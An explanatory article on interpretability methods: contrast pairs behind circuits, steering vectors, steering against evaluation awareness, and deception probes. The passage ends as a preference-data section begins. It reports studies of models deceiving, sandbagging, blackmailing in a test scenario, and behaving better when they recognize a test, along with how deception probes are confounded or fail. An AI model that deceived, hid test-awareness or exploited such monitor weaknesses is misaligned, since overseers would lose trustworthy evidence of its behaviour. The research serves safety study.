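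These findings are compatible, since a model could use one mechanism for rare and common words in the same kind of prompt, and different mechanisms for different kinds of sentence. But researchers disagree about what can be inferred about the intact model from a working circuit. Chen and colleagues believe that their alternative circuits are all active when the model runs normally. But they tested them with all other edges set to zero. The model is never in that state in use, so edges that can do the task there may not be the ones that do it normally. Bayat Makou and colleagues are more cautious, saying their results show that searches are noisy and that several small circuits can do the same job, but don't settle whether the model has several independent pathways. To find out, researchers would have to disable several of the circuits in the intact model, separately and together.

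### Guaranteed stability

Another response is to keep only the edges that survive changes to the data. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete random examples from the dataset, run the search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. An edge enters the final circuit only if a large enough majority of the searches select it. They prove that, with 99.9% confidence, the result would stay the same if someone added, removed or swapped up to a certain number of examples. That number depends on the settings and was one in their main experiments on images. In GPT-2 small, their circuits matched the perfect accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 58% fewer edges on the name task and 75% fewer on Greater-Than.

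This guarantee covers the choice of examples but not the way the researcher corrupts the prompts. A new corruption method would change the contrast for every example at once, so a certified circuit could still lose or gain edges if the researcher replaced activations with averages instead.

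## The contrast pairs behind steering vectors

Researchers build steering vectors from pairs of contrasting prompts, much as they use pairs to find circuits. A steering vector changes the model's behavior, so the choice of contrast affects that behavior as well as the measurement.

### From example pairs to a changed output

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to answer more honestly. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, give the example of asking whether the sky is often blue, with "Yes" as the honest answer and "No" as the dishonest one. The developer collects many such pairs, runs both sides of each pair through the model, and saves the activations at one layer and one token. If $h(x_i^+)$ is the activation for the honest side of pair *i* and $h(x_i^-)$ the activation for the dishonest side, the steering vector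 is

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\right].$$

When the model processes a new prompt, the developer adds a multiple of this vector to the residual stream at the same layer, replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*. The later layers take the altered activations as input, so the logits change and the model may produce different words. A positive α pushes the model toward honesty and a negative α pushes it away.

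Turner and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 as activation addition. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains that their version uses a single pair of prompts. Rimsky and colleagues' contrastive activation addition averages over many pairs, so accidental differences between the two sides of any one pair tend to cancel out.

A difference that recurs in most of the pairs remains after averaging. The formula equals the average of the positive activations minus the average of the negative ones, so pairing the same examples differently would leave the vector unchanged. Careful pairing helps only because it makes the two sets alike in other respects. If a researcher replaces the negative examples, the vector changes by the old negative average minus the new one. Swapping controls in Holland's notation involves the same arithmetic, but a steering vector can change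 direction as well as size.

Researchers also have to decide where to read the activations. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) notes that they can use the answer letter's token for multiple-choice answers but have to combine activations from many tokens for free text, which earlier studies did in different ways. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares vectors built from an instruction alone, an answer alone, or both.

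### Two contrasts for deception

An invented example shows how the contrast changes the direction, using two dimensions instead of the thousands in real activations. Suppose the first number measures dishonesty and the second measures role-play. A prompt that tells the model to play a deceptive character produces the activation (1, 1), a prompt with an honest character produces (−1, 1), and a plain prompt with no character produces (0, 0).

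A researcher who subtracts the honest character from the deceptive one gets (1, 1) − (−1, 1) = (2, 0), which is pure dishonesty. Subtracting the plain prompt instead gives (1, 1), which is half role-play. The usual measure of how closely two directions agree is their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. Here it is

$$\frac{2 \times 1 + 0 \times 1}{2 \times \sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71.$$

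Researchers can also use such a direction to detect deception, as they do with classifiers trained on honest and deceptive instructions. Multiplying an activation by the direction, number by number, and adding the results gives a score:

| Prompt | Activation | Score with (2, 0) | Score with (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive character | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Honest character | (−1, 1) | −2 | 0 |
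| Plain prompt | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless fiction | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Both directions give the deceptive character a score of 2, but only the second scores harmless fiction as partly deceptive. A researcher who tested the directions only on deceptive characters and plain prompts would see no difference between them.

The two directions can also look the same when used for steering. Adding (2, 0) to the plain prompt's activation gives (2, 0), and adding twice the second direction gives (2, 2). The model is equally dishonest in both cases, so a test that counts false answers would give the same result, even though the model is also playing a character in the second case. Someone who wants to suppress deceptive characters in particular might prefer the second direction, but calling it "the deception direction" would be misleading.

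### Different vectors, similar effects

Braun and colleagues found something similar in a real model, Llama-2-7B-chat. They used 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behavior, such as a model's willingness to accept changes to its goals. Each prompt included one or more of a prefilled answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, and five worked examples, which gives seven types of prompt. They built a vector from each type with 250 training samples per dataset, then tested all the vectors on 500 questions in the same plain format.

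On average, steering vectors from every type of prompt shifted the model toward the intended behavior, and no type clearly did better than the rest. However, vectors for the same behavior from different types of prompt had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. The most similar vectors came from prompts that all had the answer filled in and differed only in their instructions or worked examples.

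A likely reason for these differences is that Braun and colleagues recorded some activations just before the model would answer and others on the answer itself, where the model is doing a different computation. Too little data can't explain the differences, because when the team repeatedly drew 200 to 500 samples for the same type of prompt, the resulting vectors had cosine similarities above 0.99.

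Two nearly perpendicular vectors can have the same effect if the output depends on only a small part of each. Suppose both vectors share a useful component of length 1, and each also has its own component of length 3.6 that doesn't affect the answer. If all three components are at right angles to one another, the vectors' cosine similarity is 1/(1 + 3.6²), or about 0.07, but they change the answer by the same amount. Another possible explanation is that the two vectors change the answer through different parts of the model.

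The choice of vector may not matter to a developer who only wants to change the answers to such questions. It matters more to a researcher who treats the vector as the model's representation of a behavior, because steering can succeed with more than one direction. It also matters if the unrelated component has effects that the test doesn't measure, and Braun and colleagues measured only the gap between the logits of two answers.

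The average also hides a lot of failures. Steering moved about a third of the test questions in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. Braun (2025) followed this up in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, posted online in 2026, which looks for signs in the training activations that a vector will be unreliable. One is disagreement between the pairs, measured by the cosine similarity of their individual differences. The other is poor separation between the positive and negative activations along the vector, which the earlier paper measures with

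$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}},$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the two averages along that line and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ the standard deviations. Steering was more reliable when the pairs agreed and the two groups were far apart. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single straight direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behavior.

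These checks are easy to run and useful, but they can't show that a vector represents the intended behavior. In the two-axis example, a thousand pairs of deceptive characters and plain prompts might all differ by exactly (1, 1). The pairs would agree and the groups would separate perfectly, but half of the direction would still come from role-play.

### Steering toward a letter

Multiple-choice pairs can introduce their own confound. If the answer "expected" is always option C, a vector that seems to push the model toward "expected" may simply push it toward "C". Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* using NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviors as taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation. For example, cooking on a boat is taboo for the engineer and expected of the chef.

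They built vectors from matched pairs like this one, with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors, and measured how much steering favored the original letters and how much it favored the intended meanings. The results below show how much steering changed the gap between two answers' log-probabilities, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length. The results are averages over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

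| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Shift toward the original letter | Shift toward the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |

With the original letters, the two explanations predict the same result, so the test can't distinguish them. Under all five other assignments, steering followed the letter more than the meaning. The scenarios were well matched, but the answers the model was about to give differed in both meaning and letter. Gao and colleagues also found that a component with only 15.4% of the vector's squared length produced 96.3% of the letter effect. As in the calculation above, a small component can produce nearly all of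 an effect, though here the effect was on the letter rather than the intended meaning.

Reading the activations earlier, before the answer options appeared, almost eliminated the letter effect, but the resulting vectors also had little effect on which meaning the model chose. Building a vector under each of the six letter assignments and averaging them worked better. In a larger test that also varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with other symbols, averaging reduced the preference for letters over meanings in all four models. Llama and Gemma switched to following the meaning, Mistral still slightly favored the letter, and Qwen had followed the meaning from the start. The averaged vectors had a much smaller effect than the ordinary ones with the original letters (1.26 compared with 4.62), but a larger effect when the model had to choose between the words themselves (3.91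 compared with 2.85).

The letter effect varied by dataset and model. It appeared overall on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but again not in Qwen. On Social Chemistry 101, which labels actions as bad, ok or good, steering followed the meaning under all five new assignments. The Social Chemistry vectors used different layers and strengths, so the subject matter may not explain the difference.

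Gao and colleagues also tested published contrastive activation addition vectors on two Llama-2 chat models. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice questions but no detectable effect on how often the models refused in free text. The answer letters alone don't explain the multiple-choice effect, because swapping A and B barely changed it. The sycophancy vector did not increase sycophantic choices on multiple-choice questions, but it raised the sycophancy of free-text answers by 1.11 points on a ten-point scale. The seven types of prompt that Braun and colleagues found about equally effective on multiple-choice questions might therefore differ in free text.

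### Automatic pairs

Writing good pairs by hand is slow, and the opposite of a concept is often unclear. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) automates the process. To steer a model from "treasury" to "bank", the program prompts GPT-4o for two lists of guessing-game clues. Both lists contain clues that fit either word, such as "money" and "finance", but one adds clues for "bank", such as "teller", and the other adds clues for "treasury", such as "bonds". The vector is the average difference between the model's activations for the two kinds of list.

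Four filters reduce 500 candidate pairs of lists to about 130:

1. The first removes pairs that give the answer away, use vague clues such as "thing", or differ too much in length.
2. GPT-4o then checks the remaining pairs, for example that the shared clues really fit both words.
3. A probe tries to tell the two kinds of list apart from the model's activations. The program drops pairs if the probe scores below 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
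4. The last filter removes near-duplicates.

The length check removes one obvious confound, but the probe filter can't remove any, because a consistent irrelevant difference between the lists would make them easier to tell apart.

The choice of opposite still has a large effect. For targets such as "bank", Wang and colleagues built a vector from each of five source words, including "treasury", "lender" and "brokerage". The vectors for one target had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 to 0.4 with one another. The "treasury" vector worked well on sentences the model would otherwise have ended with "treasury", but often failed on those it would have ended with "lender". Averaging the five vectors worked better and also helped with related words that the researchers had left out.

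They applied the same method to refusal and honesty in Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o scored the responses from 0 to 2 for how clearly they showed the target behavior. A good vector should raise the score where the behavior is appropriate and keep it low elsewhere.

| Vector | Refusal, harmful requests | Refusal, harmless requests | Honesty, misleading claims | Disagreement, reasonable opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
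| None | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.36 | 0.58 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| AutoLexSteer | 1.66 | 0.28 | 1.54 | 0.30 |

The automatic pairs did better on all four measures. The method writes the pairs automatically, but people still decide what to contrast a behavior with. The researchers chose the source words for these behaviors by hand. For refusal they used "comply", "explain" and "roleplay", so the vector may also push the model away from role-play. They also turned off part of the first filter because it rejected sensible clues, such as "truthful" for honesty.

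### The hundred words behind an introspection test

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can report their own internal states by injecting vectors for single words and asking the models whether they noticed an injected "thought". To build the vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activation after "Tell me about bread" and subtracted an average activation as the contrast. The average came from the same request with 100 baseline words, such as "desks", "honey" and "glaciers".

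The main experiment used 50 test words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the right word about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one.

If $\bar h_B$ is the average for the baseline words *B*, the vector for word *w* is $v_w = h(w) - \bar h_B$. With another set of words *B′*, it becomes

$$v'_w = v_w + (\bar h_B - \bar h_{B'}).$$

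The added term is the same for all 50 test words, so it doesn't affect the difference between the vectors for "bread" and "silver". It therefore seems more likely to affect whether the model detects anything than which word it names.

Swapping in another random list of 100 similar nouns would probably make little difference. If activations for different nouns vary independently around a common average, the swap would add a term about 14% as long as a typical word's vector ($\sqrt{2/100}$), and longer lists would make it shorter. But a list of verbs or famous people could have a different average, and adding more verbs or people wouldn't remove that difference.

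*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives some indication of how well the usual method works. It reports an average cosine similarity of 0.032 between pairs of vectors for 500 concepts in Google's Gemma 3 27B, also built with 100 common nouns as the baseline. If the vectors have similar lengths, the component they all share is about 18% as long as a typical vector, so the baseline removes most of what the concepts have in common. This result doesn't show how often the model would notice injections with a different baseline.

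Lindsey's other tests suggest that noticing an injection doesn't require a meaningful vector. Reversed word vectors, which have no obvious meaning, were about as effective as ordinary ones at making Opus 4.1 report a thought, though the words it named followed no pattern. Random vectors made it report a thought in 9 of 100 trials, but only at a higher strength. The ordinary word vectors didn't make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias toward yes but not a shared component that affects only questions about injected thoughts.

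The baseline could also affect comparisons between kinds of words. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", while most of the baseline words are concrete. If the vectors for these nouns used the same baseline, they also contain whatever distinguishes abstract nouns from concrete ones. Repeating the test with abstract baseline words would show whether the advantage remains.

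Lindsey acknowledges that the vectors may carry unintended meanings and recommends trying different ways of building them. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) expanded the test to 821 words, but testing more words is no substitute for changing the baseline, and it is still unknown whether the results would hold with a different kind of baseline set.

### Steering against test-awareness

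A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in real use, so auditors try to suppress this awareness with steering vectors and see whether the model behaves worse. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on the model's capabilities and safety, has a section on evaluation awareness. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic's researchers used contrast pairs such as "The following is a fiction scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They also steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many parts, only a few of which are active at once. Both approaches reduced how often the model said it was being tested.

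However, a scenario can be fictional without being a test, like a request for a short story, or a test without being fictional, like a math exam. A vector built from fictional and real scenarios could therefore change how the model treats stories as well as tests, just as the direction in the two-axis example mixes dishonesty with role-play.

"Real use" isn't an exact opposite of "test" either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model that produces a particular marker more often when a prompt looks like an evaluation. Telling the model in the prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker's frequency almost to zero, while telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect. The paper suggests that a model can be in deployment and under evaluation at the same time. These were changes to the prompt rather than steering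 vectors, but anyone who writes contrast pairs also has to choose whether to contrast "evaluation" with "not an evaluation" or with "deployment".

Researchers can check a steering vector on a model trained to show a known sign when it believes it is being tested. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* trained a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluations but not in deployment. A steering vector then made the model act as if it were deployed, even during an evaluation. Auditors of ordinary models have no known sign to check a vector against.

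Researchers can compare a steering vector with control vectors built from unrelated contrast pairs. The news site gentic.news reports that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute did this with GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. The control vectors could change the model's behavior as much as the test-awareness vectors did. If that holds up, a rise in blackmail after steering isn't enough to show that the model had been avoiding blackmail because it knew it was being tested.

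A control vector can also have a large effect because its pairs contain something relevant to the test. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) built one from an instruction that asked for a large quantity and didn't mention risk. This vector changed the model's risk-taking behavior more than the vector from an instruction to take risks did. The controls that held such surface features fixed didn't have this effect, so the strong control revealed a confound in the test.

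The choice of control matters most when the effect of test-awareness is small. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models, but that this awareness had only modestly affected its behavior so far. A single control vector could easily produce a change of that size. Auditors would need to try many control vectors of the same length and check whether the test-awareness vector changes the model's behavior more than nearly all of them.

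## The instruction pairs behind deception probes

Developers can also train probes on contrast pairs like those used to build steering vectors. A probe reads a model's activations without changing them, so developers hope to use probes to catch models that deceive people in real use. The pair of instructions used to train a probe strongly affects what it detects.

### One statement, two instructions

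Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built an influential deception probe in 2025, and Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the recipe in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*. The researcher tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, then inserts a factual statement as the model's answer. The same statement also follows an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person. The researcher records the activations at one layer while the model processes the statement, and trains a classifier to tell which instruction the model received:

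$$p(\text{deceptive instruction}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Here *h* is the activation, *w* a list of weights and *b* a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 after the deceptive instruction and close to 0 after the honest one. The weights define a direction, as a steering vector does, but training picks the direction that best separates the two sets of activations instead of subtracting their averages.

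The classifier's input leaves out the last five tokens of each statement. It might include "The blue whale is the" but not "largest", so the classifier can't learn from whether the statement turns out to be true. As Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note, the inserted statements also "contain no actual deception" (quoted in Jayabahu, 2026, *The Truth Was Never Gone*). The hope is that the deceptive instruction puts the model into a state that recurs when it deceives someone for other reasons.

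Researchers usually grade probes by AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Suppose two lies score 0.9 and 0.6, and two honest answers score 0.7 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A probe with an AUC below 0.5 tends to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies, so reversing its scores would turn an AUC of 0.3 into 0.7.

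The original probe had an AUC above 0.96 on tests in which models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation. A probe with an AUC that high can still miss many deceptive cases. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents under pressure, a probe for falsification had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when the threshold allowed them on 1%.

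### Two thousand probes

Natarajan and colleagues wanted to know which choices matter most when training such a probe. They trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the set of factual statements, the layer, and the rule for which tokens to use. Then they split the variance in AUC among the four choices:

| Choice | Share of variance in AUC |
|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% |
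| Layer | 2.7% |
| Set of factual statements | 2.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% |

This is the only experiment they repeated on a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, so their other results apply to Gemma alone.

These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. Suppose three instruction pairs have average AUCs of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and switching between three layers moves the AUC by −0.1, 0 or +0.1. The variance is then 0.0267 from the pairs and 0.0067 from the layers, so the pairs explain 80% of the total. If the researchers leave out the pair with the lowest AUC, the pairs' share falls to 60%, although the remaining probes are unchanged.

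The sweep may have included pairs that shouldn't be expected to work. Of the 57 instruction pairs Natarajan and colleagues wrote, seven were controls about behavior that isn't deceptive, such as joking or protecting privacy. Including these controls could raise the share for instruction pairs, but they don't say whether the sweep included them. Combining all 57 pairs with the 12 sets of statements, five token rules and three layers would take 10,260 probes, so the 2,000 probes can't have covered every combination.

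The other choices also had uneven ranges. The three layers were 20, 25 and 31 of Gemma's 42, which leaves out almost all of the first half of the model. The sets of statements varied more, and one contained no statements. The statement sets' small share is still unsurprising, because both sides of each matched pair contain the same statements.

The scores came from 150 answers in three datasets, so the exact percentages would probably change with other tests. But the instruction pair still seems to matter a great deal, since it explained over 25 times as much variance as any other choice.

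### A pair for each kind of deception

Natarajan and colleagues believe deception comes in several kinds and that each instruction pair captures a different one. They took sixteen kinds from a 1991 book, including white lies, concealment, bluffing and forgery, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a pair for each. For dishonesty under pressure, the honest instruction was "State the truth even when it's inconvenient or unfavorable", and the dishonest one was to give the more convenient answer even if it was inaccurate.

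They tested the probes on ten datasets of Gemma's own answers. Several came from MASK, a benchmark that gives models a reason to lie. The table compares the original instruction pair with the best of the sixteen on five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Original pair | Best of the sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
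| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Convincing a user of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |

The average gain across all ten datasets was 0.108. The best pair often suited the dataset. For example, the pair about pressure did best on known facts, and pairs about concealment did best on deliberate underperformance.

The researchers chose each winner after seeing the results on the same dataset, which favors the sixteen pairs. The known-facts dataset has about 200 answers, so the score of a probe that ranked answers at random would have a standard error of about 0.04. The best of sixteen independent random probes would score about 0.57 on average, well below 0.697. Most of the gain on that dataset is therefore probably real. A large part of it comes from correcting the direction of the ranking, though, since reversing the original probe's scores would give 0.626.

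In one of two further checks, Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. A developer with labeled examples of the deception in question could therefore often choose a good instruction pair, but one who has never caught the model deceiving anyone has no such examples.

The other check used a new dataset for each of the sixteen kinds of deception to test whether the matching probe did best. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds and beat the original probe for 12. This is weaker support than it appears, because the deceptive answers came from instructing the model to deceive in that particular way, so a probe that detected only the instruction could also pass.

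The main alternative explanation is that the probes may respond to features of the prompt, such as an order to play a part, a deceptive persona or a topic that invites lying. If so, changing the instruction pair would change which of these features the probe responds to, and the choice of pair would matter as much as if there were many kinds of deception. The sixteen probes also overlap heavily. Scores from six of them, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97.

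### When the instruction and the lie coincide

Jayabahu studied the problem in a simple game. The system prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. If a researcher trains a probe to read the secret value using only conversations with allies, the true value is always also the answer the model is supposed to give. A probe for the truth and a probe for the expected answer would then have identical training data, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing.

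In conversations with rivals, the truth and the expected answer differ. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals every time, and the probe's AUC at the last layer was 0.006 for the truth and therefore 0.994 for the expected answer. The low AUC doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth or lost track of it, because a new probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, recovered the truth from the same activations with an AUC of 1.000. The new probe had about twice as much training data and may simply have detected a copy of the value in the prompt, so its result shows only that the truth was still recoverable.

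Instruction pairs have a similar problem. The training label says whether the model received the deceptive instruction, while the developer wants to know whether it lied. Let $d_h$ be how often the model lies after the honest instruction and $d_d$ how often it lies after the deceptive one, counting only cases where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie. With equal numbers of each, the two labels agree in a share

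$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - d_h) + d_d\right]$$

of cases. Jayabahu measured this with instructions of different strength:

| Model and instruction | Lies after honest instruction | Lies after deceptive instruction | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, told to lie | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to lie | 11.8% | 68.8% | 78.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, given only a hint | 0% | 3.8% | 51.9% |

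When a probe is trained on pairs of instructions to lie or tell the truth, the more reliably the model obeys, the harder it is to tell whether the probe detects lying or the instruction to lie. If the model always obeys, it lies exactly when told to, so no amount of this data can distinguish the two.

The original recipe inserts the answers, so the model has no chance to obey or disobey. Since the same statement follows both instructions, the label doesn't indicate whether the statement is false. Jayabahu tested a version in which the inserted answers made no claim about the secret value, so none could be a lie. Probes still identified which instruction the model had been given, with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.95 on new wordings and new rounds of the game.

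A more direct test keeps the deceptive instruction in every prompt and checks whether the probe can separate the times the model lied from the times it disobeyed. Only two of five sets of wordings had enough of both. The AUCs for those two were 0.607 and 0.080, so the probes did not reliably detect lying in this game. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) also found that deceptive instructions substantially shifted the activations in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, while truthful and neutral instructions produced similar activations.

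These results show that a probe can have a high AUC without detecting lies, but the game's answers are one token long, so the results may not apply to longer conversations. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing caused the failures in other studies.

### True answers that break the rules

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated truth from instructions in larger models. They gave Llama 3.3 70B fifteen personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected the false answers it gave in character. They also collected true answers to the same questions from the model as an ordinary assistant. At first, each answer kept its own prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the persona. Then they placed both answers after the persona's prompt.

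Another test put telling the truth in conflict with following the format instruction. The model had to solve a sum such as 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The probe scored correct answers in the wrong brackets and wrong answers in the right ones. The table gives the AUC for ranking true answers as more honest than false ones.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against compliance |
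|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The instruction-pair probe did worse than guessing once both answers had the same prompt. This may not be a failure to detect deception, because a model playing a flat-earther at the user's request may not be deceiving anyone. Von Klinski and colleagues, however, count as a lie any answer that contradicts what the ordinary assistant would say, since false answers can do harm whatever produced them. The arithmetic result is harder to explain as role-play, because that test involves no persona. There, the probe usually rated the wrong answer as more honest when that answer followed the formatting rule.

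This may help to explain the AUC of 0.374 on MASK. MASK's prompts push the model to lie, so honest answers go against the prompt. A probe that treats disobedience as dishonesty would tend to score those answers as more deceptive than the lies. In an example from Natarajan and colleagues, the model has to speak for Boeing and protect its reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The original probe flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe from the pair about outright lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues similarly suggest that the original probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

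### Honest text that sounds deceptive

A deception probe should also give a low score when a model says something false without trying to fool anyone. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*. They ran two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes for Llama 3.3 70B on harmless text. One probe had been trained on instruction pairs and the other on role-play. In one test, the model is an actor rehearsing the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." In others, it is sarcastic or plays a game in which only wrong answers count.

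Both probes wrongly flagged 87% to 100% of the text as deceptive in four of the tests: sarcasm, the wrong-answers game, counterfactuals and reciting a line. They wrongly flagged less than 36% when the model translated or paraphrased someone else's lie, or spoke as an alien new to Earth. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant, the role-play probe flagged 96% of the answers and the instruction-pair probe only 4%.

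Sarcasm and rehearsals set off the probes, which shouldn't happen if the probes detected the intent to deceive. They don't simply detect role-play or false statements either. The instruction-pair probe flagged almost none of the peasant's answers, which are in character and often false, such as a claim that the human eye can see evil spirits. The alien test is harder to interpret because some of its answers may be true. For example, the paper's sample answer correctly names Russia as the largest country.

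Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes react to some mixture of role-play, false information and deception as a topic. They caution that the results may not apply to other probes or models. Both probes ran on the same answers from the same model, so their opposite results on the peasant also show how much the training contrast matters.

### Deception without an instruction

If probes detected only instructions, they should fail when a model deceives without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 70B. Some prompts told the model to deceive. Others only gave it an incentive, such as a scenario in which telling the truth would have bad consequences, and another model judged whether the answer was deceptive.

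The best probe trained on instructed deception had an AUC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception, so it must have learned something besides the instruction. The type of scenario doesn't seem to explain this, because a probe trained on spontaneous cases and applied just before the model answered had an AUC of only 0.604, so the prompt gave little indication of whether the model was about to deceive. The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with about 0.01 by chance.

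Training on spontaneous deception worked better, with an AUC of 0.981 on new spontaneous cases and 0.999 on instructed ones. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can find them also finds the obvious ones. Another possible explanation is that the honest and deceptive examples both include an incentive to lie, so the probe can't use it to tell them apart.

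The results are much less encouraging for probes that target one kind of deception. Luikham also trained probes to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. Those trained on instructed cases correctly labeled almost all the honest answers, but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Probes trained on spontaneous cases correctly labeled 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions. Training on instructed omissions may therefore teach a probe to detect the instruction more than the omission. The study used one model and machine-written scenarios, and its judge agreed with a human about 85% of the time on fabrication and 82% on omission.

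The evidence fits a mixture of the two explanations better than either alone. A probe trained on an instruction pair seems to learn some signal shared with real deception, along with signals from obedience, role-play and the wording of the prompt, in proportions that depend on the pair. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports supporting evidence from Llama 3.1 8B. Probes transferred much better to three new deception datasets when they used only a few of the main directions in which the training activations varied, apparently because the rest of the training signal interfered.

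Changing the contrast can remove some of the unwanted signals. For the probe in the last row of the table above, von Klinski and colleagues added questions with an order to answer falsely and labeled the answers by whether they were true. An obedient answer to these questions is false, so the probe can't use obedience as a stand-in for truth. The probe scored perfectly on the arithmetic test, as expected after such training, but it also did best on the personas, which were not in its training data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) replaced the single instruction pair with 28 families of examples and narrowed the target from deception to statements the model believes are false.

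Passing a few such tests doesn't guarantee that a probe detects lies. Von Klinski and colleagues also tested a probe that reads the model's activations as it answers the question "Did you lie?". On Gemma 4 31B, the probe was nearly perfect in tests that set truth against compliance, the persona's beliefs and the likelihood of the answer, but its AUC was only 0.171 on true and false answers given under the same persona prompt.

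## The rejected response in preference data

Instruction pairs only train a probe, but developers use preference pairs to change how the model itself responds. Each preference pair contrasts a chosen response with a rejected one, which a person or another model judged to be worse.

### Only the difference counts

Most training methods for such pairs use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response *y* a reward *r*(*y*). If $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one, the probability that people prefer $y_w$ is

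$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \frac{e^{r(y_w)}}{e^{r(y_w)} + e^{r(y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

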